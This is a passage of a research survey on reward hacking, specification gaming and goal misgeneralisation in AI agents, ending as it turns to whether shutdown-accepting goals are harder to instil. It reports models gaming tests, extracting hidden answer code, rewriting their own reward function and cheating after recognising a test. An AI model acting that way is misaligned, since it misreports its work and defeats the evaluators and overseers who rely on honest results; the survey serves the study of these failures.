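The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often agents with tools take shortcuts, gives a more encouraging result: in this benchmark, stronger agents did not always take more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took none and completed 86 and 88 per cent of the tasks. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o completed fewer tasks and took shortcuts 0.6 and 0.9 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example answers, had the highest rate, 13.9 per cent.

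*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents one set of tests to work with and keeps a second set hidden. It measures gaming by how much worse the agent's program does on the hidden tests. Strong and weak models both did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker models did far worse on the hidden ones. The gap was generally smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though even the strongest models had some gap.

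This seems to contradict *ImpossibleBench* because the two benchmarks measure different things. *SpecBench* counts code as gaming if it passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs. A weak programmer may write such code because it doesn't know how to write anything better, a problem that more skill fixes. In *ImpossibleBench*, even a highly skilled agent can't pass honestly, so skill can only help it cheat. Real work contains both kinds of case, so a stronger agent will probably take fewer shortcuts on tasks it has become able to do and find more on tasks it still can't do.

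### From one generation of models to the next

By mid-2026, gaming was frequent enough to interfere with measuring capability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment as cheating, along with using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

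| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also noted that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect the rate. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best models of the time. The model with the highest detected cheating rate therefore wasn't clearly the most capable.

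*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes the broadest comparison over time, covering five benchmarks for agents. For each developer's models, it looks only at tasks that every model in the comparison appeared to pass, and counts how many of those passes involved deliberate exploitation. This sensibly keeps a model's overall success rate from distorting the result. The rate of exploitation generally rose from one release to the next, with some exceptions, then fell with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The largest falls were on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench.

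Those two models were among the most capable available, so gaming doesn't have to increase with capability. The comparison can't show why gaming fell, because the developers may have trained against known kinds of cheating, and the test settings, such as access to the internet or to a project's past versions, differed between models.

In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* reported that nearly every coding model tested still tried to game its reward, even though the researchers had tried to close the loopholes. Some models did so after working out that they were in a test. The researchers had looked for tasks that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail, so the results describe work at the edge of the models' ability, where a shortcut is most useful.

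A review published a month earlier, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), was more cautious and called the evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal. It drew on only two studies. In one, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate it. The review notes that such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

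The strongest evidence is that more optimisation against the same flawed measure eventually makes the real result worse. Pan's simulations and Gao's curves both show this, and the studies of reinforcement learning suggest the same. The evidence is much less consistent on what happens when the agent itself becomes more capable. Larger agents did worse on five of Pan's nine proxies and about the same in Gao's two-model comparison, while the ranking of commercial models depends on the benchmark. None of these studies gave language-model agents of several sizes identical training and tested them on tasks that were equally hard for each.

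The evidence for the recent fall in violations also depends on the researchers' ability to detect them. METR found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

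## Does rewarding the right outcome produce the intended goal?

Most of those failures began with a flawed test of success. Suppose instead that an agent earns reward exactly when it does what the designer intended. Training could still have three outcomes. The agent might pursue the intended goal. It might pursue another goal that earned the same reward in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Or it might have no single goal, only habits that worked in the situations it had met.

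These agents may look identical in training, where all of them deliver diamonds. Outside training, an agent that learned to seek shiny objects would also take cut glass. An agent without a single goal might take diamonds from a warehouse's shelves and glass from its floor, because it learned separate habits for shelves and floors.

### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. The reward was correct, since the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin. But in all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

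The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. Any agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so they also measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training method, and that agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin.

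More levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. If the coin is always at the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every level. With N levels, of which a share p have the coin somewhere else, the number that can separate the two goals is

N × p.

If the designer never moves the coin (p = 0), no levels separate the goals, however large N is. If the designer moves it in 2 per cent of levels, 20 levels in 1,000 separate the goals, or 2,000 in 100,000 (slightly fewer if some coins happen to land at the end anyway). Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further.

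A small difference in reward achieved this. An agent that always survives to the end of the level but never touches a misplaced coin scores 10 in 98 per cent of levels and 0 in the rest, an average of 9.8. An agent that always gets the coin averages 10.

A little variation in training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. The researchers also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large. This was probably because going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little reward by pursuing the wrong goal. The result of training depends on both the number of levels in which the two goals lead to different behavior and how much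 reward the agent loses in those levels by pursuing the wrong one.

A designer also has to work out which features to vary. In another maze, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a mistake if the designer wanted lines but not if the designer wanted yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals. So a reward can be correct in every training situation and still leave part of the goal unspecified.

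Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes, τ. One assumes that the agent is heading for some goal. The other assumes that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and, on average,

p_goal(τ) > p_rule(τ),

where each side is the probability that the explanation gives to the path. They tried this on paths they had constructed on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Paths that led to the goal's old location were about 8 million times more probable under the goal explanation. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route fitted the rule slightly better. The method needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

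### Skill that outran the lesson

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found a case of goal misgeneralisation that nobody had planned. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. During training, a second player often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow that player.

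Shah and colleagues replaced this guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The trained agent kept following the new guide and losing points, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random. The trained agent could see its score, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. But in training the original guide had always been right, so following it had earned as much reward as visiting the spheres in order.

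In another experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each tree it cut down. The grid held up to ten trees, and new ones appeared more often when more were standing. The chance of a new tree appearing was about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy was to cut slowly when trees were scarce.

At first the agent was clumsy and rarely cut anything, so any improvement at felling trees earned it more reward. That experience was consistent with both "cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible". Once the agent was skilled enough, it cleared the forest in most of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning from, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. With further training it learned to leave trees standing when few were left.

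Here the wrong goal did no harm while the agent was weak, caused a disaster when the agent became competent, and disappeared with more experience. This is the closest either paper comes to varying capability, and it uses training time as a stand-in for capability. The recovery depended on the trees growing back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees and could never recover.

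The agent's behaviour is also consistent with it having the right goal and a false belief about how forests grow. Shah and colleagues avoid choosing between these explanations by counting an agent as having a goal if its behaviour achieves that goal well, whatever is going on inside it. This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether the agent needed better knowledge or a different goal.

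Neither paper compared networks of different sizes. Langosco and colleagues used one network design, trained it for 200 million steps unless they noted otherwise, and mainly varied where the reward was. Shah and colleagues also mostly varied the training situations, and listed the effect of scale for future work.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

A language model can choose an unintended goal even though it already has many of the concepts that people use. Shah and colleagues showed ten conversations to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. In each one, a computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2.

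The instructions explicitly told Gopher to give the answer once all the values were known, but it followed the pattern in the examples instead. Gopher is several generations old, and such a basic error is weak evidence about current models.

When people's ratings supply the reward, it is harder to tell whether the reward was correct. OpenAI trained an early assistant, InstructGPT, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. The reward may have been correct, and InstructGPT may have learned just to be informative because its training questions were mostly innocent. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have wrongly rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right.

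In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each included one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the incorrect one, which it did 28 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the answers with a language model and then by hand, discarded those with special code, and kept 146 honest solutions for training.

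They then removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and trained the model on its honest solutions. It cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the encouragement in during training, it cheated less.

The difference probably comes from the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and in about a third the model said it intended to pass them. In one, the model considered adding special code for the incorrect tests before writing a correct program. With the encouragement removed, the training examples showed a model thinking about passing tests without being told to, and training strengthened that habit along with the honest answers.

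The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. In every model, removing the encouragement led to more cheating than leaving it in. Because the models started with such different rates of cheating, the comparison doesn't isolate an effect of capability.

Unlike in the coin experiment, the new problems here were like the training problems. The researchers tested only one kind of programming task, and they think this mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat today. They fine-tuned the models on selected answers and didn't use reinforcement learning. A reader suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning to show whether the reasoning was responsible. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but hadn't done it.

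### Many motives in place of one

Alex Turner, who advised on the experiment, saw the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than becoming the agent's goal. This view is the basis of shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. His plan for a diamond agent also relies on shard theory.

According to shard theory, an agent at the start of training acts on whatever tendencies it has. When a tendency leads to reward, training strengthens it in similar circumstances. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might acquire a tendency to pick up cans in kitchens, another to approach bins, and another to keep moving while someone is watching. In an ordinary house, these tendencies would together make the robot tidy up. In a recycling plant they might conflict, and the robot's behaviour would depend on which ones the surroundings triggered.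 A reward that can be described in one line may therefore produce motives that are more complicated.

The coin agent shows something like this on a small scale. It had a policy, which chose actions, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guided the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the policy carried on through the wall all 114 times it reached it. So the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to go right, and neither had learned to target the coin.

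*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a maze experiment that is an even clearer example of a goal that depends on the situation. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. The network seemed to learn to go to the top right when it was elsewhere, and to go to the cheese once it was there.

These networks are tiny, and the theory's main prediction is about much larger ones. A reader discussing the cheating experiment identified two questions on which shard theory differs from other accounts. One is whether the order of an agent's experiences has a lasting effect, or whether training drifts towards the simplest solution whatever came first. The other is whether agents end up with messy habits or with a goal that is separate from their skills. The reader suggested continuing to train the cheating model by reinforcement learning, still rewarding only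 honest answers. If the cheating persisted, early experience would seem to have a lasting effect, but if it faded, the drift towards simple solutions might be stronger.

Another reader thought the experiment supported a narrower claim than Turner's. Training on a passage of reasoning makes a model more likely to write similar reasoning, but it may not strengthen the internal computation that produced the passage, because a different computation might be an easier way to produce the same words. Turner's theory is about the computations, so this experiment tests it only indirectly.

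### Failures that don't repeat

If trained agents are bundles of habits, their mistakes may not point towards any one goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail. They gave each model the same task about 30 times or more and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Kitchen scales that always read 100 grams too heavy have bias, and scales that give a different reading each time have variance. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign that a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance as a sign that it is a "hot mess" and pursues no goal consistently. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if all of its error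 is scatter.

When models reasoned for longer, their errors were more incoherent. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could partly explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

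Whether larger models made more consistent errors depended on how hard the task was. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model spent reasoning about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were also more consistent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest they were about as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, although this trend was noisy. As model size increased, bias fell by a similar proportion in every group, but variance fell much less on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

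To study goals more directly, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. It is like a long, narrow valley, with the steepest direction curving 50 times as sharply as the shallowest. The optimiser made 20,000 journeys of 4,096 steps, each step the same length. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict its next step from its current position, with both written out as digits.

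The researchers then had each network generate its own paths from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so the larger networks' remaining error was mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps towards it.

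They conclude that failures of advanced AI systems are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that very few of the possible ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising one fixed thing, so an AI system shouldn't be expected to do so without considerable effort. Neither this argument nor the argument that many possible goals fit the same training accounts for the fact that training doesn't pick a system at random.

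### Does scatter mean there is no goal?

The small networks are a poor example of systems without a goal. If they had learned the right objective but couldn't follow it accurately, their results were scattered because they lacked skill. The scatter also wasn't random. Each network was set to always choose its most likely next digit, so it would take the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance came from differences between starting points.

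Another problem with error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is that it equals the pass rate for a single software test in the programming tasks, where the researchers scored each test as passed or failed. If a model passes a test in a share q of its attempts, the total error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the variance divided by the error is q.

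| Attempts passed, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

A model that improves from 6 passes to 24 becomes four times as incoherent by this measure, even though its variance is unchanged. Over many tests, the result depends on how the failures are spread across them, and the comparisons of model size used a different error formula for general-knowledge questions. Still, a rise in incoherence on hard tasks could partly reflect models going from always failing to sometimes succeeding. That change doesn't explain the finding about long reasoning, because the longer attempts weren't more accurate.

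An agent's answers can also vary because its goals depend on the situation. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers showed each model ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set. If a model's answers changed with the examples, they counted the change as variance. An agent with a separate, stable goal for each context would therefore look incoherent, although anyone who knew the context could predict what it would do.

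Most of these questions tested knowledge, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily evidence about the model's goals. The safety questions are more relevant. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though they chose this example because its variance was among the highest they saw. The model may have had no settled preference, or it may just not have had a consistent way of answering a hypothetical question.

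Hägele and colleagues' forecast of accidents applies best when the designer has rewarded the right thing. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws. But they worry that if an objective is badly specified, its flaw will come to dominate the error as models become more capable, because both the scatter and the model's departure from its training objective would shrink towards zero.

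The researchers found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but didn't affect the bias. Averaging works for exam questions, but not when an agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

### What forecasters expect

Because there is so little evidence from large models, AI forecasters have had to rely on judgement. For the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Kokotajlo set out the goals that an imagined system called Agent-3 might have. Agent-3 can do the work of human research engineers ten times faster, and it understands human concepts at least as well as people do. Its training is almost entirely automated. AI systems do much of the grading, and part of the training uses written instructions about how Agent-3 should behave.

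The table gives the probability that each kind of goal will feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour, according to Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, whom he lists as Thomas and Eli. An agent can have several kinds of goal, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written instructions specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
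| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Earning reward or high scores | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, such as knowledge or resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

These numbers are opinions that the forecasters gave in April 2025 about a system that didn't exist yet, and they called themselves extremely uncertain. They disagreed widely about whether the system would pursue reward itself. One argument that it would is that any agent with a different goal will sometimes score lower in training, which will then change the agent. But conflicts between that goal and reward may be too rare to matter, and most people don't make reward their aim even though their brains also learn from it.

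All three thought Agent-3 would probably have different goals in different situations. In Kokotajlo's example, the system follows its written instructions when they clearly require or forbid something, and otherwise does whatever earns reward. He compares it to a company that never openly betrays its charitable mission but chooses the most profitable option whenever the mission is open to interpretation.

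## Why goals equally short to state differ in how hard they are to test

Rewarding the right outcome was easy in the coin game because the program detects when the agent touches the coin. Many goals that are just as short to state have no such signal, and a goal's length is a poor guide to whether it has one.

Researchers have asked agents in the video game Minecraft to obtain a diamond, and to build a waterfall and photograph it. Each task takes about one line to describe. A program can test for the diamond by reading the inventory, the game's list of what the player is carrying, but nothing in the game records whether a waterfall makes a good picture.

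### A diamond in the inventory

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer to obtain a diamond in Minecraft using only rewards, with no examples of human play. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, because diamonds are deep underground and reaching them requires making a series of tools. An agent that starts by acting at random would almost never get that far, so a reward for the diamond alone would teach it very little. The researchers therefore rewarded the same twelve items as an earlier competition, beginning with a log and ending with an iron pickaxe and a diamond. They gave one point for each item, regardless of its value.

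Dreamer could earn a point for each item only once per game. A second log added nothing to its score, so it had to move on to other items, whereas the boat that spun in circles could keep collecting the same power-ups. Dreamer also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each it recovered. These amounts cancel out, so it couldn't raise its score by hurting itself and healing.

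The version published in *Nature* in 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, reports that every Dreamer training run found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. But by the end of training, Dreamer still got a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of its games, so a goal that is easy to test can be hard to achieve. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, later presented an agent that learned to obtain diamonds entirely from recorded play, without practising in the game.

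Even this test needed fixing. The competition's software ended the game as soon as the agent broke a block of diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond fell to the ground and the game ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the point. Hafner and colleagues found problems like this by having people play the game, and they removed the rule.

The reward also differs from "maximise the amount of diamond". A second diamond earns nothing, and an agent that always stopped at the iron pickaxe would score 11 points out of 12.

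### A waterfall for human judges

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes four Minecraft tasks that the organisers chose because they expected rewards for them to be hard to write. Entrants had to build agents that could find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen some animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. In the waterfall task, the agent took the photograph by throwing a snowball. A program could detect falling water, but the organisers also wanted the picture to look good.

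They therefore used human judges. The organisers ran each agent in newly generated worlds and recorded videos. A judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill then turned thousands of these choices into a rating for each agent, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each rating x using the average μ and the spread σ of the ratings for that task:

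score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1).

Dividing by at least 1 prevents tiny differences from becoming large ones when all the agents perform alike.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team called KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and the next best team 0.21. KAIROS built its agent largely by hand. Its members wrote a program that took the agent through the task in stages, and trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things such as mountains and water.

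Another team, NotYourRL, tried to learn the missing reward from comparisons between video clips. It didn't have time to ask people, so it labelled the clips by rule, ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The learned reward matched these labels more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. A network could learn to match the labels by recognising human play, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

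Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues recruited judges online for the 2022 contest and asked them to explain their choices (*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, 2023). The researchers discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049. The evaluation also included two expert players and an agent that acted at random.

| Task | Best entrant | Expert players | Random agent | Comparisons judged a draw |
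|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 0.56 | 1.94 and 2.52 | −1.80 | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 | −1.29 | 31% |
| Pen animals | 0.28 | 2.52 and 2.46 | −1.14 | 44% |
| Build a house | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 | −1.16 | 44% |

The cave-finding task has the shortest description and produced the fewest draws, so people could usually tell which agent had done better. The best entrant was still far behind the experts. People can find a task easy to judge even if nobody has written a program to score it.

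The team with the best waterfall again combined image recognition with hand-written scripts. KAIROS returned with a method that learned a reward from people's preferences and scored −0.32 on the waterfall, slightly below the organisers' basic agent at −0.23. Human judging therefore let the organisers rank the agents without giving the teams a reward they could easily train on.

That basic agent came from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft. OpenAI had trained another version of VPT further with a reward for diamonds, and that version obtained a diamond in 20 per cent of its attempts. OpenAI had a ready-made test to train its agent against, while the entrants had none for waterfalls. The results don't show that waterfalls are harder to make than diamonds are to find, though, because the contest limited entrants to four days of training on one graphics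 processor.

Human judging was also noisy. In 2021, judges called 80 per cent of comparisons a draw, and the organisers thought a repeat might reorder the top three teams. Scores from different years are not comparable because they depend on who else entered. Today a developer might have a model that can interpret video do the judging. This would cost less, but an agent trained against the model could learn to exploit its mistakes, as happened with Gao's reward models.

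### What a short description leaves out

The instructions for the 2022 contest were much longer than the names of the tasks. The animal pen had to stand next to a house, have a gate, and hold at least two animals of one kind and none of any other. The agent also had to avoid harming the village, and the organisers explained that this ruled out taking animals from existing pens. In the cave task, they told entrants not to dig down from the surface.

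*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes how such an omission affected an agent in a simulation. The designers wanted the agent to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent wasn't touching the block. Stacking the blocks is fairly difficult, so the agent turned the red block upside down instead, which put its bottom face on top.

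The table adds conditions to the test one at a time. The agent in the experiment found the second trick, and the other tricks are illustrations.

| What the test requires | An easy way to pass |
|---|---|
| The red block's bottom face is high up | Hold the block in the air |
| In addition, the agent isn't touching the block | Turn the block upside down |
| In addition, the top face is above the bottom face | Balance the block on some other object |
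| In addition, the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block | None that is obvious |

Each missing condition lets an agent pass the test in a way that is easier than doing the task. A designer can add these conditions because the simulator stores the position of every face, and a few of them bring the test close to the meaning of "on top of". Adding conditions works less well for testing whether a waterfall is beautiful. A designer could require a minimum height or a view of the mountains, but an ugly waterfall could meet both requirements.

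### Short goals that an ordinary reward can't express

A designer may know exactly which behaviour is acceptable and still be unable to write a reward that expresses it. Engineers usually make the reward depend only on the current situation and the action the agent takes in it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward can express certain simple tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

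In a smaller version of the problem, a robot moves back and forth between a left room and a right room. Each room has a red button and a green button, and the robot presses one on every visit. It switches rooms whichever button it presses. The goal is to press the same colour in both rooms, either red or green.

Write L(x) for the reward for pressing colour x in the left room, and R(y) for pressing colour y in the right room. Each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the robot starts on the left, its total is

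V(x, y) = [L(x) + γR(y)] / (1 − γ²).

Adding the totals for the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once. So does adding the totals for the two policies that mix colours. Therefore

V(red, red) + V(green, green) = V(red, green) + V(green, red).

Suppose the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, so that each has the highest possible total, V*. The totals of the two mixed policies must then also add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so both equal V* and the mixed policies are optimal too. The designer can't even make both acceptable policies slightly better than both mixed ones, because the left side of the equation would then be larger than the right.

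Even if the buttons affect where the robot goes next, making both acceptable policies optimal requires both buttons to be best choices in both rooms, as long as the robot visits both rooms under either policy. The robot then loses nothing by pressing a different button in each room. Abel and colleagues gave their proof for the mirror-image task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

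Adding a small memory solves the problem in this example. If the state includes the colour of the last button pressed, the designer can give 1 point whenever the robot presses that colour again. The goal is the same length as before, but the environment now records the information used to calculate the reward. Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on an agent's whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them may be impractical. Their result matters less for a language model if its developers score the whole transcript of its work, because the transcript records that history.

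The researchers also devised an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express. They proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where the agent will work before choosing the reward.

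*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what the agent could do as well as what it does. For each kind of task, it gives exact conditions under which an ordinary reward is enough.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal mathematics offers a much better test than Minecraft does. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof, so persuasive writing can't make an invalid step pass.

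Someone has to write the statement to be proved, and a proof checker can't determine whether it means what the writer intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "n − 5 + 5 = n for every natural number n" is therefore false, because the left side is 5 when n is 3.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 from a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, who believed that the Lean statement matched the problem on the website. The mistake predated both the Lean statement and the website, because Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them.

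The mathematician Terence Tao explained that without this condition, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a proof within hours. The proof was valid for the exact statement Alexeev gave Aristotle, but that statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had meant to pose.

Mathematicians knew they had to check the statement separately. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users started by Nguyễn (2025), Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was correct. No program could do this, because it required knowing what Erdős had wanted to ask.

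Mis-stated problems may also be over-represented among a system's early successes. A system that tries a long list of open problems will tend to solve the easiest ones first, and some of those will be easy only because they are worded incorrectly. An unexpectedly quick proof is therefore a reason to reread the problem statement.

People can reduce this risk by writing or checking the statement themselves. For another Erdős problem, number 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to write the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has published the Lean statements for a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, so anyone can check them for mistakes. Checking is especially useful here because a model can pass by proving either the conjecture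 or its negation. If a mistake in the wording made a conjecture false, the model could pass by disproving the misworded version.

### What makes a goal hard to test

These examples suggest that a designer can predict how hard a goal is to test better from three questions than from the goal's length: whether the environment records the outcome, whether the goal's concepts have a fixed meaning, and whether an agent could fake success. Nobody has measured how well these questions work across a large sample of goals.

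Minecraft records every diamond a player picks up, but the real world has no such record, so a designer there has to use a proxy such as a camera's count. The difference in difficulty can also be small, as with the robot in the two rooms, which needed only one extra piece of information.

Different judges can reach the same answer when a goal uses fixed concepts. They would agree more readily on what counts as "carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms" than on what counts as "beautiful", at least if they share the same physics. But they can also agree on the wrong test. Every term in the Lean statement of problem 124 had an exact meaning, but it wasn't the statement Erdős had intended.

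Whether an agent can fake success depends on the agent as well as the goal. Dreamer could act only through the game's controls, so it could not edit its inventory. An agent with access to the computer running the game might change the item count directly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every real-world specification is stored somewhere physical, such as in a computer's memory or a person's head, where an agent may be able to alter it. A goal can therefore become harder to test as agents become more capable, even if its wording, concepts and measuring instruments stay the same.

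## Are goals that oppose self-preservation and power harder to instil?

One goal may be harder to instil than another even when a designer has a good test for each. "Make diamond" and "stop when told to" are both short goals. But an agent that can plan will work out that staying switched on helps it make diamond, and that stopping on request means giving up that advantage. AI safety researchers call goals like "stop when told to" anti-natural because they oppose the instrumental drives.

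The hypothesis is that an anti-natural goal is harder to instil than an equally complex goal that isn't anti-natural, and that this gap in difficulty grows as agents become more capable. Developers could make up for a fixed gap by paying for more training. If the gap grows, a method that makes today's agents accept shutdown may stop working on more capable ones.

### Why deference might go against the grain

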